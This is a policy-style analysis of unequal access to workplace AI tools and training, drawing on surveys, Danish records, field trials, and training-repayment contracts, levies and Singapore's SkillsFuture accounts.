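Many employers still offer no AI. According to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), 47% of employees in Gallup's survey for the second quarter of 2026 said their organisation had adopted AI tools, up from 41% three months earlier. More employees, 52%, said they used AI in their job, so some must have used it without their employer having adopted it. In the New York Fed's survey, nearly half of workers had no tool from their employer. But those figures include cleaners and drivers whose jobs may have little use for AI, so the share of workers whose employers withhold a useful tool must be smaller.

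Some workers decline AI tools that are available to them. Carrier Management describes a lawyer who tried AI for legal research and found that even tools built for legal work made up information. In the Jobs for the Future survey, 52% of workers felt no need to develop new skills because of AI, and the share of all respondents who wanted to know AI tools better had fallen from 48% to 37% in a year. Workers may also expect to gain little from working faster. Among those who told the Northeastern researchers that almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more work since it became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people used it.

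Most AI use at work still depends on the worker's own initiative. Ipsos asked 512 regular users why they used it, and 51% said only or mostly because they chose to, while 14% said only or mostly because their employer required it. The rest gave both reasons. This favours workers with confidence and some control over their day, and leaves out people who would use AI if somebody showed them how.

Lack of time or money stops some people who want to learn. In a Jobs for the Future survey, 37% of respondents said limited time kept them from becoming more familiar with AI tools, 33% named the cost of courses and tools, and 30% named difficulty finding reliable information. The share of workers who said they had the training and resources they needed to use AI in their job fell from 45% to 36% in a year, according to The National CIO Review's *Workers Grow More Uneasy About AI as Employer Support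 Declines*.

Formal training is associated with better results, but it may not cause them. In the Northeastern survey, about a third of AI users, or about 15% of all workers, had received formal training from their employer. That 15% is close to the New York Fed's figure for the share of workers offered training. Among the trained users, 83% saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of other AI users. Employers may have trained the people whose work suits AI best, and firms that provide training probably also provide better tools.

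Even if training caused the whole difference, extending it to every current user would raise the share of users who save an hour from about 72% to 83%. That would help about five in every 100 workers, far fewer than the 55 in 100 who do not use AI regularly. Training might do more good by getting people who do not use AI yet to start, but a comparison among users cannot show that.

Evidence from Bick and colleagues suggests that workers may learn to use AI for more tasks by using it. Workers who were already using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, or about 9% of the 4.7 tasks that an average worker does. The researchers also estimate that a worker who uses AI for ten percentage points more of their other tasks is about five points more likely to use it for a given task. To avoid measuring only enthusiasm, they based this estimate on differences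 in how widely other people use AI for the worker's tasks. If people learn this way, a clerk whose employer forbids AI loses the time it would save today and also misses the practice that would make it useful later.

### Part-time, self-employed and unemployed people

In the New York Fed's survey, part-time workers were much less likely than full-time ones to use AI at work. This may be because employers train them less, as theory predicts, or because many of them work in shops and restaurants. The survey does not separate the two explanations.

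The Northeastern survey and Gallup's job quality study both include people who work for themselves or on contract. Neither gives a separate figure for them among its main findings, nor do the other surveys described above, so claims about these workers' access to AI rest on theory.

A self-employed translator pays the whole cost of an AI tool and keeps all the gain, so Becker's theory gives no reason to expect underinvestment if the translator has the money and time. A contractor who works inside a client's systems also needs the client's permission. The client may well provide a license for the length of the contract, because it can reassign the license afterwards, but it has little reason to pay for general training.

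Gig workers, who take jobs through an app, are in a weaker position. A courier who works for two delivery companies can learn a skill from one and use it for the other the same day. Neither company can expect to keep any of the return on that training, so neither has reason to pay for it. Either might still build AI into its own app, which it keeps if the courier leaves.

People without a job have no employer to provide them with AI tools. The June poll by Ipsos included about 220 such people, but it asked only those in work how much they used AI. It found that 41% of people without jobs believed AI was harming their line of work, compared with 27% of those in work. Those without jobs can use free versions of AI tools, as many people do. Bick and colleagues found that 55% of all adults under 65 used generative AI outside work in May 2026.

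Unemployed people are likely to miss the learning that happens at work. Bick and colleagues found that the factors that lead people to use AI at work also predict use at home. By contrast, 37% of the learners in the Jobs for the Future survey had paid AI tools through their school or college. Few people in that survey turned to public job services for help, and only 8% looked to local workforce boards for information about AI.

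### Workers in poorer countries

All of these surveys cover rich countries. Hartley and colleagues surveyed 14 of them and found that fewer than a quarter of workers used generative AI in Italy, Canada and Japan, while about 40% or more did in the United States, Ireland, Britain and Australia. These countries can all afford the tools, so income alone cannot explain who uses AI. But the survey doesn't measure workers' access in poorer countries such as India or Nigeria.

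Price seems to matter far more where wages are low. A standard seat at $240 a year breaks even if it saves 4 hours a year for a worker who costs the employer $60 an hour, but it has to save 120 hours a year, or about two and a half hours a week, for a worker who costs $2 an hour. Agents at $6,000 a year could never pay for themselves by saving the $2 worker's time, because that worker costs only about $4,000 for a 2,000-hour year.

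The cost of learning, however, is lower where wages are lower. The thirteen paid hours of learning in the earlier example would cost only $26 for a worker on $2 an hour. For such a worker the tool is the larger expense, so cheap or free versions could improve access more in poor countries than in rich ones. These calculations assume that vendors charge the same price everywhere, which they may not.

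### The groups compared

The table lists each gap and its most likely cause. A gap that exists because the job has little use for AI is not a sign of exclusion.

| Group | Size of the gap | Likely cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers without a degree | 30% of high-school graduates use AI monthly, against 74% of people with graduate degrees | Jobs with less use for AI, and less training | Strong on the gap, weak on the cause |
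| Low-paid workers | 19% save an hour a week in households under $50,000, against 54% at $100,000 or more | Jobs with less use for AI, and less to gain for the employer | Strong on the gap, weak on the cause |
| Women | 27% save an hour a week, against 38% of men | Occupation, less training and less interest | Strong on the gap, moderate on the cause |
| Workers aged 18 to 24 | 25% save an hour a week, against 39% of those aged 25 to 44 | Junior jobs in shops, restaurants and offices | Moderate |
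| Workers aged 45 to 64 | 28% save an hour a week, against 39% of those aged 25 to 44 | Unclear | Moderate on the gap |
| New recruits | 70% have never been consulted on AI in their first year, against 56% of all workers | Employers' choices | Weak, since consultation is not the same as access |
| Clerical staff | 8% of receptionists and 34% of insurance clerks use AI, against predictions of 54% and 61% | Employers' rules, missing training and little freedom at work | Moderate, and the clearest sign of exclusion |
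| Health and hospitality workers | 26% and 20% save an hour a week, against 74% in information and technology | Mostly hands-on work, with confidentiality rules in health care | Strong on the gap, moderate on the cause |
| Staff of small firms | No clear gap in use (29%, against 27% at larger firms) | Workers find their own tools | Moderate, from 2025 |
| Part-time workers | 25% have used AI at work in the past year, against 43% of full-time workers | Jobs with less use for AI, and a smaller return on training | Moderate on the gap, weak on the cause |
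| Self-employed, contract and gig workers | No separate figure in these surveys | No employer with reason to pay for general skills | Theory only |
| Unemployed people | No figure for use in these surveys | No employer | Theory only |
| Workers in poorer countries | Outside the coverage of these surveys | The price of tools compared with wages | Arithmetic only |

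## What experiments and linked records show

Surveys show that women, clerks and low-paid workers use AI less, but they don't show how much of this gap employers cause, because employers choose whom to support and workers choose where to apply. Researchers can get closer to causes by following the same people through official pay records, or by studying workplaces where some staff received a tool at random or earlier than their colleagues.

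### Employer support in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of Danish workers to government records of pay, hours and occupation through December 2024. With the national statistics office, they invited 115,000 workers to take part in late 2023 and again in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, such as accounting, teaching, software development and office work. About 25,000 people at some 7,000 workplaces replied each time. The paper's latest figures on use come from the 2024 survey, so they are two years old.

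By late 2024, employers encouraged about 43% of these workers to use chatbots, allowed another 21% to use them without encouraging it, and banned 6% from using them. The table compares similar workers in the same occupations.

| What the employer provided | Workers who had used a chatbot for work |
|---|---|
| No support | 41% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% |
| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
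| All three | 93% |

Seven percent of workers without support used a chatbot every day, compared with 18% of those who had encouragement alone and 28% of those who had all three forms of support.

Encouraging workers to use AI costs an employer almost nothing, yet it was linked to more use than providing a company chatbot or training was. Encouraged workers also reported saving more time and doing better work. Workers who had training or a company chatbot but no encouragement reported smaller benefits. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some employers provide training and chatbots mainly to prevent misuse.

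This support was not assigned at random. A keen worker may choose an employer that encourages AI, or notice a policy that colleagues miss. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using colleagues' reports of the employer's policy, and got similar results. They also found that characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, so two accountants at similar firms can have very different support. These findings make it more likely that the support itself matters, although the encouraging firms may already have had keener staff.

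### Gaps between men and women

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the same paper, compared men and women in the same occupation. Without encouragement, women were about 12 percentage points less likely than men to have used a chatbot for work. The gap was 5 points with encouragement and 3.6 points with training from the employer. The age gap was also about 40% smaller with encouragement.

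Some of this narrowing is arithmetic, because the gap can't be large once nearly everybody uses the tool. Overall, 47% of workers without encouragement had used a chatbot, compared with 83% of those with it. If half of the workers were women, about 47% of men and 59% of women without encouragement had not used one, compared with about 15% of men and 20% of women with it. Far fewer women are non-users among encouraged workers, but these women are still about a third more likely than the men to be non-users.

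Training seems to help women more than encouragement does. Training was associated with a smaller gap between men and women at every level of use, while encouragement alone may have widened the gap in daily use. In the 2023 survey, women were also more likely than men to cite lack of training as an obstacle. By late 2024, only 30% of workers had taken a course on chatbots.

Bans deter women more than men. Where employers prohibited chatbots, use was about a third of the usual level, but some 80% of the gender gap remained. Assuming, as before, equal numbers of men and women, roughly 20% of men and 11% of women would still be using them. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson found something similar when they asked Norwegian students about hypothetical rules, as many of the men said they would keep using ChatGPT after a ban. An employer that forbids AI, or leaves the rules unclear, may therefore mostly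 exclude people who are careful about rules.

The gender gap in using ChatGPT for work had already narrowed between the two Danish surveys. Among comparable workers, women were 15.9 percentage points less likely than men to have used it in 2023 and 12.3 points less likely in 2024, while overall use rose from about 40% to 49%. Most of the employers' initiatives began between the surveys and may explain part of the change.

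In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), Humlum and Vestergaard gave people in the 2023 survey information about the gains from ChatGPT, but this did not change their use of it. Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that other obstacles were stopping workers who already expected to benefit.

### Why pay hardly changed

In late 2024, Danish chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged use and 4% more if it did not, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how users' and non-users' pay and recorded hours had changed since the release (a difference-in-differences design). The changes were almost identical, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people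 who said they saved more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7% said AI had not affected their earnings.

This gives employers some encouragement, since Acemoglu and Pischke's condition for paying is that output rises by more than pay. In the 2025 version of the paper, users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, and only an estimated 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. For a worker who costs $15 an hour, 2.8% of a 2,000-hour year is 56 hours, worth $840. At most about $60 of that would go to the worker, leaving the employer more than $400 ahead after paying $360 for a seat.

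The calculation relies on workers' own estimates of the time they save, which can be badly wrong. In a trial from early 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer. The Danish workers may also have gained in ways that pay records don't show, such as finding their work easier, and two years may be too short for any gains to affect pay.

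Some chatbot users may gain by changing jobs. By December 2024, users worked more hours in newly entered occupations than non-users did, by about 4% of a full-time job. The link was strongest for IT support and, less clearly, for office clerks, where newcomers can choose their own tools and don't need a licence. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched occupation than for other Danish employees. But people often change occupation for better pay, and the comparison is not with people who switched without using AI. If chatbots do help people change jobs, employers have reason to worry about turnover even while average pay is flat.

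### Trials in customer support and office work

Several firms have let researchers observe what happens when some staff get an AI tool before others. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) summarises the main results in testimony to a US Senate committee.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the staged introduction of an AI assistant among 5,179 customer support agents. They estimated its effect by comparing agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. The assistant increased problems solved per hour by an average of 14% in the 2023 working paper and 15% in the published article. New and less skilled agents improved by about 34%, while the most experienced and skilled hardly improved. The assistant also made agents less likely to quit.

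The largest office trial, by Dillon and colleagues, randomly offered Microsoft 365 Copilot to some of 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Workers who used it spent 31% less time on email, had more uninterrupted time, and finished shared documents sooner. Time in meetings did not change significantly. The gains came in work that people could reorganise without their colleagues changing too. The clearest difference in who benefited was between firms. Humlum and Vestergaard note that a worker's firm was a main influence on whether they took up the random offer. A licence therefore gives less access at some firms than at others, which is consistent with the Danish results on encouragement.

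Rinehart also describes trials by Noy and Zhang on writing, Cui and colleagues on programming, Dell'Acqua and colleagues on business problems, and Choi and colleagues on legal analysis.

| Trial | Who took part | Effect of AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 graduates doing writing tasks | About 40% less time, 18% higher quality | People with less expertise |
| Cui and colleagues | Programmers at three large companies | About 26% more tasks completed | Programmers with short tenure |
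| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Knowledge workers doing 18 business tasks | 12.2% more tasks completed, 25.1% faster | The less skilled half |
| Choi and colleagues | Law students | Much faster work, little consistent gain in quality | The least skilled |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also gave some participants a short introduction to the tool, and these participants did better than people who received only access. This is rare experimental evidence that even brief training helps. The researchers also set a complex management problem that they expected the AI to handle badly, and people who used AI on it were 19% less likely to get it right. Novices may find it hardest to tell which tasks the AI handles badly.

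Beginners do not always gain the most. In a study of entrepreneurs by Otis and colleagues, generative AI helped strong performers more than weak ones. At the National Bank of Slovakia, where researchers randomly assigned AI to staff, it was especially useful for non-routine work that calls for judgement. An employer with results like these would have less reason to give its clerks AI.

### Putting the AI in the trainer's hands

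An employer can also use AI to train workers who don't use it themselves. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) examines the call centre of a large European financial firm in 2023. Its 147 agents worked in five teams, each with its own trainer, and most agents had a one-to-one session of 30 to 60 minutes about every two weeks. Trainers used to prepare by listening to three of an agent's calls, which both agents and trainers considered a poor sample. The firm then gave two trainers software that analysed every call for topic, length and the agent's way of speaking. One of their teams started in May and the other in July, and the other three teams served as a comparison.

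The new sessions cut the average call by about a minute, or 9% to 10%. Agents with short tenure became 17% faster, and those with long tenure became 7% faster. Newer agents put callers on hold less often to look for help, while experienced ones used fewer filler words. Customers were slightly more satisfied, though that result is uncertain. Only two teams were treated, so an unusually good trainer in one of them could have affected the estimates.

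This arrangement avoids much of the employer's usual worry about general skills. The software stays with the firm, the paid sessions were already taking place, and much of what agents learned concerned the firm's own products. But the agents did not learn to use AI, so they are no better prepared for a job that requires it.

The firm also gained less than the percentages suggest. The agents handled 187,839 calls between February and December, or about 1,280 each, so a minute off each call would save an agent roughly 21 hours over that period. The number of calls depends on customers, and the average agent did not take more calls per day, though agents did handle more on the busiest days. Apart from those days, the firm would profit from the saved time only by giving agents other work or employing fewer of them.

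### Why large gains for novices may not persuade an employer

If novices gain the most, excluding them forgoes much of a tool's benefit. Suppose a new support agent costs $15 an hour and solves two problems an hour. A 34% improvement raises that to 2.68, or 1,224 more problems over an 1,800-hour year. At the original cost of $7.50 per problem, the extra work is worth $9,180, about 25 times the price of a $360 seat. The gain from an experienced agent who barely improves might not cover that price. An employer that reserves its seats for senior staff could therefore be giving them to the workers who benefit least.

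These figures give an employer a strong reason to buy a novice an AI assistant, but a much weaker reason to pay for a course. If the assistant makes a newcomer nearly as productive as a veteran, the firm can get most of the gain without teaching anything. The firm also loses less when a veteran quits, so it has less need to train a successor.

The employer may also lose the trained novice to a rival call centre with the same assistant. The result on quitting favours the employer, since in the earlier bookkeeping example a fall in yearly turnover from 40% to 20% made the course worth paying for. The trials did not test whether an assistant reduces turnover enough to change an employer's mind.

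Novices may also perform better with AI without learning much. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. The AI improved their practice work, but once it was taken away, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version designed as a tutor avoided most of this loss. The participants were students, not employees, but a trainee given only an AI licence could have the same problem and leave the job with fewer marketable skills.

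### What employers plan when they expect automation

Trials of AI tools give little evidence about whether firms will keep training beginners. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) studied that question through a vignette experiment with recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms, covering over 100 occupations. The recruiters read about hypothetical situations and said what they would do. The situations varied at random in the share of an occupation's tasks that would be automated and how soon.

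*The Effect of Automation on Firm-Based Training* (Gschwendet, Schilter and Wolter, 2024) reports an experiment in which firms planned to offer fewer training places in response to automation, with larger cuts when automation covered more tasks or came sooner. Both results matched the experiment's registered predictions. The cuts were larger in routine occupations, in occupations more exposed to AI, and at large firms.

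A firm might cut training places because it expects to need fewer trained specialists, or because it still wants specialists but no longer finds it worthwhile to train them, as in Garicano and Rayo's model. Gschwendt and Schilter call the second case an erosion of the training pipeline, and it accounted for less than a third of the average planned cut. The proportion was substantially higher where firms expected AI to take over a large share of the tasks, and in routine and exposed occupations.

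An outside grant might save training places that firms cut because training was no longer profitable, but it would do little for people training for jobs that firms expect to disappear. Most of the planned cuts appear to be in training for such jobs.

Plans in a hypothetical case can differ from behaviour. The German firms that Muehlemann followed took on more apprentices after adopting AI, though they mostly adopted older kinds of AI.

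Training of existing staff may respond differently. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025, using more than 80,000 email addresses from the official register. The advisers first estimated how much of the work in four tax and audit occupations could be automated. Randomly chosen respondents then saw some of a federal research institute's estimates, which were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Most respondents had guessed lower than the institute.

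Those who saw the expert estimates raised their own and became more likely to plan further training, including in legal software and AI skills. Their hiring and dismissal plans did not change overall, and neither did the vacancies they advertised. They expected higher revenue and profit but hardly any extra wage growth. A legal schedule largely fixes German tax advisers' fees, so the added revenue would have to come from clerks serving more clients.

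These employers expected to keep most of the gain, which gives them a reason to pay for the training. They expected this even though tax clerks had been scarce for years, which would normally push wages up. But the experiment measured plans, and a firm that intends to train "its staff" may mean its advisers more than its clerks.

The Swiss and German results are consistent with each other if firms favour the people they already employ. For example, a tax firm could send its current clerks on an AI course and take on one fewer apprentice next year. The clerks would have better access to augmentation, while the young person who did not get the apprenticeship would have none through an employer.

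### Young workers in exposed jobs

US payroll records suggest that some young people are already finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, covering millions of workers. In the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 6% since late 2022, while employment of older workers in equally exposed jobs had grown by 6% to 9%.

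The main estimate compares workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, so a firm's general difficulties cannot explain the difference. The estimate is a 16% relative fall for the youngest group, with no significant change for older ones. In occupations with few graduates, however, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to workers aged up to 40. Pay differed little.

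The researchers also used records of people's requests to Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the work from those where it mostly helps the worker. Young people's employment fell in the first group and grew in the second. That is good news for augmentation, but people who are never hired into a job exposed to AI also don't get an employer's AI tools, permission to use them, or paid time to learn them.

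Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that causes other than AI may have contributed, and other researchers have disputed the link. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in young people's employment in several exposed Danish occupations, but the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Young workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8%, and the researchers calculate that these workplaces could account for at most 0.14 points of the fall, or about a quarter. The rest might come from the wider economy, or from employers that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. Frank and colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT's release. But the payroll study found that exposure did not predict young people's employment in earlier years, even during the pandemic.

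Studies of AI adoption have found both losses and gains for workers. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) analysed the résumés of 62 million US workers at 285,000 firms, identifying adopters by their job adverts for people to build generative AI into the business. Junior employment fell sharply at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment barely changed. These results may differ from the Danish ones because firms that hire specialists to integrate AI are probably attempting something more ambitious than workplaces that merely encourage chatbot use. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports higher earnings and little change in unemployment in exposed occupations, but averages like these can hide losses among the youngest workers.

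*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a paper from Denmark's central bank, uses the newest Danish records to track firms that first used AI in 2023, following them until late 2025. It estimates how far each firm's employment departed from its earlier growth path, compared with firms that did not use AI. Adopters were 6% below their path after two years and 11% below it by late 2025. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which shrank by hiring less, not by dismissing people. Employment fell furthest in exposed occupations and among young graduates, and wages did not respond.

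The 6% gap after two years is hard to reconcile with Humlum and Vestergaard, who rule out effects above 2% on total hours over about the same period at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Some of these workplaces had only recently begun to do so, which would dilute any effect among early adopters. The bank's estimate depends on growth in 2021 and 2022, when many firms were recovering from the pandemic. If early adopters had grown unusually fast in those years, some of their later slowdown would have happened anyway. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the slowdown.

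### What short trials in willing firms leave open

Firms that let economists study a new assistant have usually already decided it is worth trying, so the results may overstate what a reluctant employer would gain. The results also don't show how much that employer would pay for the tool. In ordinary firms, managers choose who gets access, whereas a trial by design gives the tool to people a manager might have passed over. The 34% gain among novices therefore measures what they could do with access, not whether employers will provide it.

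These studies are also limited by the periods they cover. The call-centre data cover eleven months, so they would not include a rival's higher offer to a trained worker who is poached in the third year. The Danish records run longer and show no rise in pay, but they end before many employers had begun to use agents.

The tools have also changed since most of these trials. In a 2023 trial by Choi and colleagues, GPT-4 made law students faster but didn't reliably improve their legal analysis. In a trial Schwarcz and colleagues published in April 2026, newer tools raised 137 law students' productivity by 50% to 130% on five of six kinds of task and improved quality on at least four. Larger gains make it easier to justify paying for a worker's seat, but if an agent can complete the whole task, the employer may no longer need the novice who would have used it.

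A different experiment could directly measure employers' willingness to pay. Researchers could offer randomly chosen firms a year of free seats and paid learning time for all their staff, including part-timers and temporary workers, and then charge the full price. They could then see which workers' seats and learning time the firms chose to pay for.

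## What is known about other ways to pay

Employers have the least reason to pay for workers who change jobs often or work few hours, and no reason to pay for people they don't employ. Workers, governments and AI companies can each pay for part of what employers don't. The table shows what five such arrangements cover. None includes permission to use AI on an employer's documents, which only the employer can give.

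| Arrangement | Tools | Training | Paid time to learn | Reaches people without an employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts to repay training costs | No | Yes, but leavers owe the cost | Depends on the contract | No |
| Levies and subsidies to firms | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Grants and accounts held by workers | In Singapore, for six months | Yes | In Singapore, for long courses only | Yes |
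| Public provision of tools | Yes | Not by itself | No | Yes |
| Free plans from AI companies | Limited versions | Little beyond online guides | No | Yes |

### Contracts to repay training costs

Under a training repayment agreement, the employer pays for a course and the worker owes some or all of the cost if they leave before an agreed date. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, gives the example of a $9,000 course for truck drivers. A driver who quits in the first year owes the full $9,000, which falls to $6,000 in the second year and $3,000 in the third.

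These contracts offer a way around one obstacle in Becker's theory. A trainee truck driver cannot pay for a course through lower wages, because it costs several thousand dollars and lasts only two or three weeks. The wage would have to be far below zero. Under a repayment contract, the firm pays for the course upfront, and the driver owes money only if they leave early.

Whether the contracts reduce quitting is less clear. Suppose a driver would gain $5,000 by moving to another firm, and the present employer would gain $3,000 by keeping the driver. Without a contract, the employer will offer at most $3,000, so the driver leaves. With a $6,000 penalty, the driver could offer the employer $4,000 to cancel the debt, leaving both better off. The driver leaves in both cases, and the contract changes only whether the driver pays the employer. This result, known as the Coase theorem, depends on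 each side knowing what the other wants and being able to bargain easily.

Hoffman and Burks (2017), in *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training*, studied training contracts at a large American trucking firm. The firm had trained thousands of new drivers a year for free. It then introduced a penalty for quitting within 12 months, and some years later switched to an 18-month contract under which the amount drivers owed for quitting shrank over time. State approval took longer in some places, so the training schools adopted the contracts at different dates, and the researchers could compare drivers from schools with and without each contract.

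Both contracts cut quitting by about 15%, mostly as the end of the contract approached. Drivers hired under the contracts were no more productive than earlier recruits, which suggests that the contracts changed drivers' behaviour rather than attracting a different kind of driver. In a simulation based on records of 699 drivers, the contracts raised the firm's profit from training and left drivers somewhat worse off than free training with no contract.

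That result shows that repayment contracts make training more profitable, but not that they lead firms to train more people, since this firm was already training drivers without them. Hoffman and Burks warn that a ban on these contracts might still make firms train fewer people.

The earlier bookkeeping example gives an idea of how much such a contract could matter elsewhere. A firm with 40% yearly turnover expected to get back $1,440 on a $2,000 course, so it refused to pay. If a one-year contract cut turnover by 15%, to 34%, the return would rise only to about $1,640. But the 34% of clerks who left in the first year would each owe $2,000, an average of $680 per clerk trained. The firm would profit if it collected a little over half of that. Most of the improvement comes from these debts, and a firm that relies on them has less reason to make people want to stay.

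Contracts that make workers repay training costs if they leave seem a poor fit for basic AI training. Few employers would pursue a former clerk for $390, the wages for thirteen hours of learning. The contracts make more sense for junior lawyers or engineers who need long training and whose work no longer covers the cost of training them, because a novice without savings could in effect borrow from the firm.

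### The harm to workers, and new legal limits

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency, collected workers' accounts of these debts in 2022. Its report *Consumer risks posed by employer-driven debt* (2023) describes a nurse who left a hospital, received a demand for $18,000 and went back to work there because of the debt. Other workers did not see the contract until their first day, or never received a copy. In a nurses' union survey cited by the bureau, only half of the hospital nurses with such agreements had known they were taking on a debt. Most of the responses the bureau received came from individuals, academics and campaign groups, and few came from employers, so they are better evidence of the kinds of problems that occur than of how common those problems are.

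ProMarket points out that firms can also overstate the cost of training, especially when they provide it themselves. A worker who leaves then owes a fee that has little to do with any skill gained.

Nobody knows how common the contracts are. In a 2014 survey of about 11,500 American workers, 4.1% had one. The share was 7.6% in a 2020 survey, but only 254 people answered, so that figure represents about 19 workers with a contract. In the 2014 survey, 7.4% of workers with graduate degrees had one, compared with at most 2% of those with no more than a high-school education. Outside occupations such as nursing and trucking, the contracts seem mainly to support training for people whom employers already favour.

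California has banned most of them, but only in contracts signed from 1 January 2027. The original law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025), applied to contracts signed from 1 January 2026. A second law, approved on 30 September 2026, delayed the start by a year and cancelled the earlier version for the whole of 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 1697* (2026), an analysis for legislators, the delay gives employers and unions time to adjust their collective agreements.

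The second law, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, bars employment contracts from requiring workers to pay a debt because the job has ended. An employer that breaks the rule owes each worker the greater of their actual losses or $5,000. The law exempts approved apprenticeships and tuition for a degree that the worker's present job does not require. For tuition, the contract must be separate from the employment contract, the debt must shrink in proportion to time served, and a worker dismissed for anything other than misconduct must owe nothing. A short course in AI is not a degree, so from 2027 a Californian employer cannot make repaying its cost a condition of the job.

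Colorado bars employers from recovering the cost of normal on-the-job training, according to Mayer Brown (2026). New York has passed a ban on contracts that make workers repay training costs, with an exception for tuition, fees and materials for a "transferable credential". Law firms disagree on whether the ban starts on 19 December 2026 (Tomezsko, Shea and Woodruff, 2026) or 13 February 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The federal government does little to restrict these contracts. Mondaq reports that the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board has withdrawn an earlier memo on them.

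ProMarket describes a model law, drafted in 2021 for states to copy, that would ban repayment agreements for general training and allow them for specialised training. But firms most need the protection of these agreements when training is general, which is also when workers lose most from being tied to their employer, because other firms would pay for what they have learned.

### Levies and subsidies to firms

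A training levy is a payroll tax that a firm can recover by spending on approved training. Britain introduced one in 2017, at 0.5% of payroll above £3 million a year, to fund apprenticeships. Governments can also refund part of a firm's training costs or reduce its tax bill. These schemes are meant to narrow the gap between what firms choose to spend on training and what would benefit the economy. Ma and colleagues used a model to estimate this gap at 7% of net output.

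The main weakness of training subsidies is that firms collect public money for training they would have paid for anyway, which economists call deadweight. In the bookkeeping example, a firm with 20% turnover buys the $2,000 course without help, while a firm with 40% turnover would lose $560 on it. A refund of half the cost leads the second firm to train its clerk, but it also gives the first firm $1,000 for a course it would have bought anyway. If four clerks work at firms of the first kind for every one at the second kind, the government spends $5,000 for each extra clerk trained.

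Two evaluations suggest that this is a serious problem. From 2002 the British government's Employer Training Pilots offered firms free or subsidised courses for staff with few qualifications, and compensated firms for the working time spent on them. *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2011) found no statistically significant effect on how many eligible workers received training in the first three years. In the Netherlands, employers could claim an extra tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training* (Leuven and Oosterbeek, 2004) found that workers just over 40 were 15% to 20% more likely to receive training than those just under 40, largely because employers had postponed training until the deduction applied.

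The British result matters most for AI, because the pilots paid for time as well as courses. Time is the larger part of the cost of learning an AI assistant, so it is discouraging that paying for it had so little effect. Employers already provide a lot of ordinary training, which leaves a subsidy little to add. A subsidy for AI training may add more, because only about 15% of American workers report getting such training from their employer.

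Small firms gain less from these schemes because applying costs about the same for one worker as for twenty. Suppose the paperwork takes ten hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, or $600. A firm that claims a $1,000 refund for one clerk keeps $400, while a firm that claims it for twenty clerks keeps $19,400. Small firms that are exempt from a levy also have nothing to reclaim, and a tax deduction is worth little to a firm with no profit.

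Singapore will let firms deduct up to S$50,000 a year of spending on AI in 2027 and 2028, according to Invezz (2026). A subsidy for tools is especially likely to fund purchases that firms would have made anyway, since a standard seat already pays for itself if it saves a $15-an-hour worker half an hour a week. The government also plans to work with industry bodies to train small and medium-sized firms in AI, according to SkillsFuture Singapore's *COS Highlights 2026* (2026). That may help more, because small firms would not each have to pay to organise a course for a few people.

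### Accounts that workers hold in Singapore

A government can instead give the money to workers. They can then learn things their employer would not pay for, and people without an employer can get training too. Singapore runs the best-known national scheme, SkillsFuture. Since 2015 it has given adult citizens a credit to spend on approved courses, and the minimum age is now 25.

SkillsFuture Singapore reports that more than half of eligible Singaporeans aged 30 to 75 have used their credit (*More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit*, 2026), so up to half have left it unspent over ten years. In 2025, 606,000 people took training supported by the agency, up from 555,000 the year before, while the number of participating firms fell from 24,000 to 23,000. The agency attributes part of the rise to a one-off top-up that expired at the end of December. Some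 of those learners may only have changed when they trained, as Dutch employers did when they postponed courses.

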